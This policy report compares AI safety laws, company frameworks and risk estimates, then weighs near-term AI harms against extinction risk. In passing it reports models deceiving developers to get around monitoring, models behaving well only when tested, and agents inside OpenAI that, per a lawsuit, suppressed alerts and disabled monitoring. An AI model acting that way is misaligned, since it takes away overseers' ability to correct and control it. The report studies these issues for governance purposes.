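Current laws mostly require AI developers to write, publish and follow safety rules, but developers decide how much risk is acceptable. The laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice all cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The companies' own rules are stricter for some of these risks than for others. Anthropic's, for example, require specific safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, but for loss of control they mainly require reports and set research goals.

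### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the first American law on frontier AI safety, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 53 applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and most of its duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

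- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

This list closely matches the three near-term risks, but it leaves out AI-assisted cyberattacks that people direct. If a gang used a model to find weaknesses in 40 hospitals and the gang's members directed the attacks, the attacks would not meet the definition even if the damage exceeded $1 billion. People also directed the AI-assisted attacks that British and American agencies warned about in late 2026.

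The law has no higher category for extinction, so an incident that seriously injured 51 people and one that killed everyone would both count as catastrophic.

SB 53 also contains a version of the uplift test. A model's information doesn't count if people could get something substantially similar from a public source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't excuse each new model on the grounds that the previous one was nearly as helpful, since several small increases in helpfulness can add up to a large one.

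A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets danger thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages the risks of using models internally. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment. It must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework. For the smallest company covered by these rules, the maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

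The reporting rule is stricter for loss of control than for misuse. Developers have to report most kinds of incident only if they cause harm. But they must report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a sect used a model to try to make a nerve agent and failed, the developer would not have to report the attempt. The reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident, so it does not prevent slow detection like that in the Medicare case.

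California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on 16 November 2026. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the legal grounds as unfair competition and public nuisance, and does not mention SB 53. The penalty for unfair competition is $2,500 per violation by each defendant, so 400 violations would equal one maximum fine under SB 53. The state is also asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up related profits, whereas the only penalty for developers that break SB 53's safety rules is a fine. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. An OpenAI spokesman said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI,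 seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after amendments brought it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two laws define catastrophic risk the same way and require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

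The main differences are in enforcement. Developers in New York have 72 hours to disclose an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul announced that the amended act would lower these to $1 million and $3 million, Mondaq reported. The office's power to write rules may matter more than the fines, because it could make vague duties more exact without waiting for legislators.

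In the European Union, the AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks. A developer can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. According to Chin, the code covers four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation, which is not in the American definitions, means using AI to change people's beliefs or behaviour in harmful ways.

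The code goes further than the state laws because signatories must set their own limit for each risk in advance and must not proceed with a model that exceeds it. Breaking the code is not an offence in itself, but a company that fails in its duties under the AI Act can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

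### Three proposals in Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Proposals have since become stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

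| Bill | Who tests the models | Control over release | Limits on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | No |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developer needs approval before every release of an advanced model | No |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Model must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block it | Yes |

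The SAFE AI Act does the most to address loss of control. It would require companies to test models before using them internally, as well as before release. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

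The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and the other two bills have none. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 14-fold in 18 months.

The first version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, aimed to set national standards so that rules would not vary by state, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not signed up to the revised bill. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

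### How capability thresholds work

The laws leave so much to company frameworks that what a company must do about a risk depends largely on the thresholds in its framework. In principle, a company tests a model against a threshold, which is a level of danger it has already described. If the model has reached that level, the company applies stronger safeguards or holds the model back until it can.

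A good threshold needs a measurable trigger and a measurable response, so that an outsider can check both. For example, a company could write, "If beginners with the model write workable laboratory plans twice as often as beginners with only the internet, we will not release the model until expert testers have failed to defeat its safeguards in 100 hours." The company should also leave a safety margin, since its tests may underestimate what the model can do.

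Real thresholds are less exact. The table summarises the main ones in Anthropic's 2026 policy, OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework.

| Company | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control and self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with known weapons, and a separate level for new ones | No formal threshold | Sabotage by a model with access to sensitive assets; AI progress at twice its 2018–2024 pace |
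| OpenAI | Meaningful help for people with basic training to make a known weapon | Automated attacks on hardened targets | A generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Uplift that adds to expected harm on a severe scale | Uplift that adds to expected harm on a severe scale | Ability to get around basic oversight; AI progress at about twice its 2020–2024 pace |

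Only the self-improvement thresholds include numbers, while those for biology depend on words such as "meaningful" and "severe". But the numbers are of little help without an agreed measure of the overall pace of AI progress, and none exists. In February, Anthropic (2026) admitted that determining that a model had not crossed an earlier version of its research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

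The responses to reaching a threshold are more specific for biology than for sabotage or faster AI progress. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a model at Anthropic's weapons thresholds must have at least a specific set of protections, including filters, limits on access and security against theft. For a model capable of serious sabotage, Anthropic promises to describe the model's abilities and how it monitors them. For a model that doubles the pace of AI progress, the company promises to pursue goals in a published safety plan, but says these goals are not "hard commitments".

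Vague wording can also make a rule hard to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without extra measures that its own framework required. The dispute was partly about whether the model had enough autonomy to need them. OpenAI said the criteria were ambiguous, but a lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group, said they looked clear to him. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project's founder found the alleged violation especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". Companies have little reason to write clear rules if they can escape penalties because their own rules are unclear.

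### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's earlier policies publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if it couldn't provide those safeguards. Anthropic removed the commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's main argument was that a pause by one company would let less careful competitors take the lead. One executive said it made little sense to commit unilaterally "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could force it to adopt very costly safeguards or stop. It replaced the promise with regular risk reports and the safety plan.

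Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. The old policy already had an escape clause if competitors did not adopt similar safeguards, and they preferred honesty to a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't keep. They still thought the change made the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and worried that other developers would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

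On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the new policy's threshold for doubling the pace of AI progress, "based on what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed in current ones (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

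Anthropic held back models from general release without a binding promise to do so, which is some evidence for its claim that it can be flexible without being reckless. But it can end the pause whenever it likes, and the pause doesn't necessarily stop it from using the models for its own AI research.

### How good are the rules?

The most detailed review of company rules is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve considerably by adopting practices that others already use.

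Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers not yet identified. The researchers called measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" because companies usually described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would apply.

These scores measure companies' written policies rather than their conduct, so a careful company with a short document would score badly and a careless one could score well. The scoring also involved judgement, and the standard came from earlier work led by one of the same researchers. Anthropic's 34% was for the policy it replaced two months later. Still, the finding on loss of control probably isn't just a result of how the policies were scored, since Anthropic's current policy has the same weakness.

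An Australian study looked at government measures instead. It borrowed the method of Britain's National Risk Assessment, which rates threats by likelihood and severity. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) explains that 64 experts in AI and governance considered five threats:

- AI agents that are incompetent or untrustworthy
- agents that exceed their authority or pursue goals of their own
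- misuse of altered open-weight models
- easier access to dangerous capabilities, such as making weapons or conducting cyberattacks
- developers losing control of a model

The experts estimated the chance that each threat would cause more than nine deaths or more than $20 million of economic harm within five years. Their estimates were 40–50% for access to dangerous capabilities and 10–20% for loss of control. They put the likely annual toll in Australia from access to dangerous capabilities at 201 to 1,000 deaths, or $2 billion to $20 billion of damage. Depending on the threat, 78% to 93% of them judged the government's measures inadequate.

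The experts saw misuse as more likely, but at least three-quarters of them found the measures inadequate for every threat. The threshold for harm was low, so the 10–20% is not an estimate of the chance that humanity permanently loses control of AI. The experts also had little data to work from, so their answers are better evidence that they were dissatisfied with the measures than of the exact size of the risks.

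### Measurability or priority?

Companies are understandably less exact about loss of control because they don't know how to measure it. A tester can ask a model for help with a virus and have an expert grade the answer. Finding out whether a model would undermine its developer is harder, because it might behave well only when it detects a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, therefore assesses this danger through a chain of eight argued claims instead of a score. One claim, that catastrophic harm from hidden, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated", may be an honest summary of the evidence but is not usable as a threshold.

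Measurability doesn't explain everything. Hacking is probably the easiest of the three dangers to test, yet Anthropic removed references to cyber operations from its policy in February. It gave no reason, but Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have decided such attacks were unlikely to be catastrophic.

Companies could also set exact rules about the conditions that make loss of control more likely, even if they can't measure the danger itself. They could limit how many hours an agent runs without human review, require monitors to catch a set share of planted misconduct, or stop an experiment after a set number of security alerts. These rules would be no harder to check than rules about biology, but they would slow a company's own research, whereas filters against weapons requests mostly affect customers, few of whom have a legitimate need for the blocked help. The imbalance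 between the two sets of rules therefore probably reflects companies' priorities and the burden on their research, as well as scientific difficulty.

### Agreeing on triggers in advance

In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), Raj Panjabi argues that governments should decide in advance which events would require action and what action to take. In 2023 the White House learned that a strain of bird flu had infected a Cambodian man and killed his daughter. Panjabi's team had already agreed to treat sustained spread between people as the sign of a possible pandemic. Nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases, so he advised against alerting the president. Having an agreed trigger kept officials from dismissing a real emergency or reacting to a false one.

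Panjabi proposes three triggers for AI and biology, each with a matching action:

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve a laboratory problem that used to need an expert's judgement | Independent testing of models before release |
| Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated genetic sequence or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarks and tracing for biological design tools |
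| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA suppliers and cloud laboratories |

The principle is sound, but these triggers are weaker than the one for bird flu. "Substantially" is as open to dispute as the wording in company frameworks. Governments would also need most of the actions in place before a trigger is met, because without tracing, for example, they might never learn that a sequence came from AI. A stronger version would start testing and screening now and reserve the triggers for harsher steps, such as withdrawing a model.

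Panjabi's triggers cover only biology, but the same approach could work for loss of control. Boone writes that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A rule agreed in advance could require a company to stop using such agents until outside investigators had confirmed a fix. SB 53 might require the company to report an incident like this, but not to stop using the agents.

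Triggers also depend on governments hearing about incidents in time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report by an international group of experts, found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The report also favours setting thresholds in advance.

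## How should likely, limited harms be weighed against possible extinction?

Extinction deserves a great deal of weight even if it is unlikely, because it would kill everyone. But when governments decide what to fund next, they also need to consider how much each measure would achieve, and a measure against extinction may achieve far less than one against cyberattacks or outbreaks. Experts' estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity differ by a factor of more than a hundred, and philosophers disagree about how much the loss of future generations should count. The case for spending more to prevent extinction holds despite much of this disagreement, because it can be made by counting only people alive today. The main weakness of that case is the lack of evidence about how much any particular measure would reduce the risk.

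### Comparing expected lives saved

The usual comparison multiplies three numbers:

expected lives saved = chance of the harm × deaths if it happens × share of the risk that the measure removes

Suppose a government can afford only one of two equally expensive programmes: better screening of DNA orders or research on controlling AI. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance over the next decade of an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, and a 0.1% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people. Better screening would cut the chance of the outbreak by a fifth. The research would cut the chance of extinction, but nobody knows by how much.

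| Programme | Chance of the harm | Deaths | Share of the risk removed | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 5% | 100,000 | 20% | 1,000 |
| Research, if it helps a little | 0.1% | 8 billion | 1% | 80,000 |
| Research, if it barely helps | 0.1% | 8 billion | 0.01% | 800 |

The research is 80 times better than the screening if it removes 1% of the risk, and slightly worse if it removes 0.01%. The two programmes are equally good if the research removes 0.0125%. No experiment could show whether it removes more or less than that. The screening is much easier to test, because officials can send suppliers fake orders for dangerous sequences and count how many the suppliers catch.

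Neither programme is likely to save anyone. The screening has a 1% chance of preventing the outbreak (a fifth of 5%), while the research has at best a one in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction. A minister who wants the better chance of saving somebody would choose the screening, while one who wants to save the most lives on average would choose the research, provided it removes more than 1/8,000 of the risk.

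### What experts estimate

The best-known estimates of extinction risk differ in who made them and what they cover. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, gave his own judgement as a philosopher who had studied many kinds of existential risk. Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, explain that his figure for AI combined a 50% chance of human-level AI within a century with a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe if it arrives. They also cite a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which later ran the surveys on biological attacks, held a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters estimated the risk and tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

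| Who | Outcome caused by AI | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | 10% |
| Machine-learning researchers, 2022 | Extinction, or permanent and severe loss of power | Not specified | 5% (median) |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |

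The middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less, and the lowest quarter gave figures close to zero. All these estimates predate the 2026 incidents in which agents broke into real computer systems, so we can't use them to judge how those incidents should change anyone's view.

The survey of 272 experts that judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe is more recent. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran it as a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. There were three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible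 to catastrophic. They did this once on the assumption that nobody took new precautions and once on the assumption that governments and companies took "pragmatic" ones. These are the five risks that they expected to be most severe:

| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
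| Competitive dynamics (racing between developers or states) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The order means little, because only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from both malicious people and misaligned AI, so the ranking doesn't put misuse clearly ahead of loss of control.

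These estimates are also not estimates of extinction risk. An event counted as a catastrophe if it caused at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths, and the estimates for 2030 in those ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The Delphi figures are also averages, which a few very high answers can raise, while the extinction surveys mostly report medians.

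The experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities. When Saeri and colleagues asked everyone to name their three greatest concerns, the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which only 26.8% named. Some participants had volunteered for the study and may have been more worried about AI risks than their colleagues.

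The study gives a rough idea of the share of risk that precautions remove, which is the hardest number in the formula to estimate. The experts thought pragmatic precautions would cut the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by about 43%, from 21% to 12%. For misalignment, they expected a fall from about 17% to 9%, or 47%, so they evidently didn't think that risk was much harder to reduce. But Saeri and colleagues didn't specify the precautions or ask which ones would work, so a government can't use these figures to choose between them.

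### Are these numbers good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think governments should disregard estimates of extinction risk from AI, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers, but nobody has records of similar species that built advanced AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid impact from physics and the frequency of small impacts, but no comparable theory predicts how AI and governments will develop. Estimates of extinction risk from AI therefore rest on personal judgement.

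A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their estimate of extinction risk is reliable. If two forecasters knew the true probability of every event, but one never gave a figure below 1%, that forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet by one common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the other forecaster was better. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of extinction risk are too high, partly because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it.

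They conclude that governments should choose policies that would do good even if the extinction risk is negligible, and should not restrict AI development based on such estimates. In their view, a democracy that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, which a forecaster's hunch does not provide.

Hickman (2024) replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that people make predictions anyway, and that words such as "negligible" hide how much they disagree. Probabilities can also show what would change someone's mind. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, and a worried colleague puts it at 10%. If an AI-assisted attack then shut down the American power grid for a day, the sceptic might raise their estimate a lot, while the colleague, who had expected something like it, would hardly change theirs.

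Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, also points to its record on Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The site's users put the chance of an invasion at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, and Russia invaded on 24 February. That is impressive, but it is only weak evidence that anyone can estimate the chance of extinction by 2100, because invasions have many precedents and the outcome of this forecast was known within weeks.

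Uncertainty also weakens the case that extinction risk is negligible, because nobody can show that without being able to estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk, but there are no precedents for judging that claim either.

A government can sometimes avoid choosing an estimate of extinction risk by asking how low the risk would have to be to change its decision. In the earlier example, the screening saved 1,000 expected lives. The table shows how much of the extinction risk the research would have to remove to save the same number.

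| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Share the research must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 960 million | 0.0001% |
| 3% | 240 million | 0.0004% |
| 0.38% | 30 million | 0.003% |
| One in a million | 8,000 | 12.5% |

Under any of the first three estimates, the research needs to remove only a tiny share of the risk. If the risk is one in a million, the research would need to remove an eighth of it, which is a lot to expect from one programme. So this choice depends much less on whether the AI experts or the superforecasters are right than on whether the true risk is thousands of times lower than either group thinks.

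Narayanan and Kapoor argue more convincingly about burdensome restrictions than about research. A ban on open-weight models would certainly place a serious burden on people who use them for harmless purposes, so it needs stronger evidence than a research grant does.

### Do future generations raise the stakes?

So far the comparison has counted only people alive today. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad recounts the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the second war would be many times worse, even though it kills only 1% more of the population, because survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants. After the second, there would be no more people, music or science.

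Ord makes a similar argument based on how long humanity could last. Our species is about 200,000 years old, and the Earth should remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, enough for millions of future generations. Those people can't vote on or protest the risks we impose on them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put numbers on this idea in 2013. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. On the same figures, research that removed 0.01% of a 0.1% extinction risk would save a billion lives on average instead of 800, which is more than the screening could ever save.

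Some people who think the distant future matters still think it is a mistake to focus only on existential risk. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) object that Bostrom's approach treats almost every future as either nearly worthless or nearly ideal. They think we could also improve the long-term future by influencing which values and institutions become permanent, and who holds power. Concentration of power, which worried many of the Delphi experts, could therefore be as important as extinction even if nobody dies.

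In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count fully, but objects to Bostrom's arithmetic. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries, the risk of extinction would have to stay below about two in a million per century. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. A seemingly tiny reduction in extinction risk over the whole billion years therefore requires every century to be roughly 100,000 times safer than Ord thinks this one is, and we have little influence over what people do thousands of centuries from now.

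Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* uses a simple model in which each century of human life has value *v* and the chance of extinction in each century is *r*.

- If humanity survives this century, the value of this century and all the later ones we can expect is *v* / *r*.
- A measure that removes a share *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*.
- The value of the measure is therefore (*f* × *r*) × (*v* / *r*) = *f* × *v*.

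If later centuries are as dangerous as this one, removing a tenth of this century's extinction risk is worth a tenth of a century of human life, whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%. A higher risk makes prevention more urgent, but it also means humanity probably won't last as long anyway, so there is less future to protect, and the two effects cancel out.

The same problem affects cost estimates. Thorstad re-examined a well-known calculation for a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of biological extinction by 1%. One version had put the cost at $31 to $1,600 per year of life saved. When he included a 20% risk of extinction from all causes in each century, that rose to between $12,500 and $625,000. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100. But under the most favourable of the three versions he examined, the programme still cost only $50 to $200 per year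 of life. The result therefore depends heavily on assumptions that nobody can check.

Defenders of Bostrom's conclusion can reply that the risk won't stay high. Ord thinks we live in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", in which humanity has gained the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to control that power. If we get through it, later centuries could be far safer. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.02% in every later one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth 100 centuries of human life, compared with a tenth of a century if every later century also carried a 20% risk.

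Thorstad considers the time of perils hypothesis poorly supported. AI could help end such a period by detecting new pathogens and preventing wars, but further inventions could keep creating dangers. Even someone who gives Ord's view only a 1% chance of being right would value the measure at one century or more, which is at least ten times its value in the simple model. A small chance of an enormous future can therefore dominate the calculation, which many people regard as a flaw in this reasoning.

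### Should tiny probabilities decide everything?

Suppose a stranger asks for £10 and says that otherwise a trillion trillion people will die. He is almost certainly lying, but if the number of lives is large enough, the expected number saved by paying outweighs the £10, however small the chance that he is telling the truth. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice.

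Some decision theorists would ignore any probability below a certain level. That protects you from the stranger, but the level is arbitrary, and people could exploit it by splitting a large risk into small ones. If a regulator ignored every risk below one in a million, a company could run 1,000 factories that each had a one in two million chance of destroying the same city. The regulator would ignore every factory, even though the total risk to the city would be about one in 2,000.

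Fanaticism is a serious worry for Bostrom's calculation, in which a change of a millionth of a percentage point outweighs almost everything else a government could do, but much less so for the claim that AI could cause extinction. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is about one in 260, and people routinely insure their homes against less likely events. Any one grant may well have only a tiny chance of preventing extinction. Any one seat belt also has a tiny chance of saving a life, but governments require seat belts because together they save many lives. They could judge AI safety work in the same way, as a whole programme.

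### Counting only people alive today

Shulman and Thornley think a democracy could not base its policy on the argument from future generations. If losing those generations were an overwhelming loss, a government should cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and voters would soon remove it. Shulman and Thornley instead base their case for reducing the risk on the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution.

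Their programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would cut the chance of a global catastrophe, defined as at least five billion deaths, by 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then runs as follows:

- The world has fewer than nine billion people, so an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five in nine.
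- Cutting the chance of the catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves at least 181,500 American lives on average, out of 330 million.
- The lowest value that the Department of Transportation puts on a life is $7 million, which makes those lives worth $1.27 trillion.
- The benefit arrives at the end of the decade, so they discount it by 7% a year, the highest rate agencies normally use. That leaves $646 billion.

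The programme passes the cost-benefit test even though the calculation leaves out foreigners and almost everyone not yet born. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive today. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5 percentage point cut in risk is more realistic, which would make the benefit more than five times the cost.

The result depends on the size of the cut in risk, which they defend only by calling it a low bar that the programme would plausibly meet. At their valuation, the programme breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. Most of the programme concerns biology. AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in measures they price. That $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a global catastrophe by one in 65,000. A reduction of that size seems plausible for a well-run programme, but nobody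 has shown that one would achieve it.

Much of the spending would also help against smaller harms, since better protective equipment and faster detection of new diseases would be useful in any pandemic. The calculation doesn't count those benefits. So, at least in biology, a government can often use the same money to protect against both likely and extreme harms.

Counting only existing people can also favour accepting a high risk of extinction. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that everyone alive will otherwise die, and that highly advanced AI might cure ageing. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if their yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch such an AI immediately or never, launching would increase average life expectancy as long as the chance that it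 killed everyone was below 97% (because 3% of 1,400 is about 40). If the AI extended people's average remaining life to only 60 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

But governments and companies can also wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, roughly 0.8% of the world's population. Even if advanced AI would have prevented all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would save lives if the delay cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. In his models, a delay of up to several years is often best when the starting risk is high and safety research is making progress.

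The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly a case for rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's conclusion is more limited. In a post introducing the paper, he says that any overall judgement would have to include other important factors. For example, he deliberately left out future generations, which are his main reason elsewhere for giving extinction so much weight. The paper is still a useful reminder that delay has downsides and that cost-benefit analysis should include them.

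### Is existential risk really distant?

Forecasts of the time until dangerous AI arrives have become too short and too uncertain for anyone to rely on it being many decades away. If that were certain, it would be reasonable to deal with near-term risks first, because later governments would be richer and know more about the systems they had to control.

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview about artificial general intelligence (AGI) recorded in July, Ord gave a median date of 2038 for transformative AI. He meant AI that could take over the world or at least double the pace of science. He was 80% confident that it would take between about three years and more than a hundred, and could not rule out its arrival within nine months. In 2020 he had given human-level AI only a 50% chance of arriving within a century. The two definitions differ, but he clearly now expects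 advanced AI much sooner.

Ord, a sceptic by the standards of the field, argues that nobody knows how many abilities AI still lacks, and that growth in computing power may slow. Recent training methods also work best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, whereas an AI learning to run a café this way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

Ord also doubts that recursive self-improvement will cause an explosion in AI abilities. Writing code may not be what limits AI research, which also depends on choosing good questions and inventing new concepts. Progress could level off as the remaining problems get harder. The November letter from AISI's directors and Anthropic's statement to investors that month point to faster change, but they don't establish that an explosion is coming. They are consistent with the temporary acceleration that Ord already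 considers possible.

Even a temporary acceleration in AI progress could be dangerous. If five years of progress happened in one, safety research might fall behind, and society could miss the small accidents that usually prompt new rules. A model with harmful goals could pass them on to the successor it was helping to build. The leading company or country could also get several years ahead, which would encourage its rivals to take more risks.

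Forecasts of advanced AI also depend heavily on how forecasters define it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a Metaculus question about whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040, for which the combined forecast was a 96% probability. They agreed with the figure but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined intelligence by scores on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. An AI could pass those exams without being able to escape human control.

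A wide range of possible arrival dates for transformative AI is a stronger reason to prepare than to delay. If the probability outside Ord's range is split about evenly between earlier and later dates, he gives transformative AI roughly a 10% chance of arriving before mid-2029 and a 50% chance of arriving by 2038. A government that planned only for arrival in 2038 would be unprepared in half the cases.

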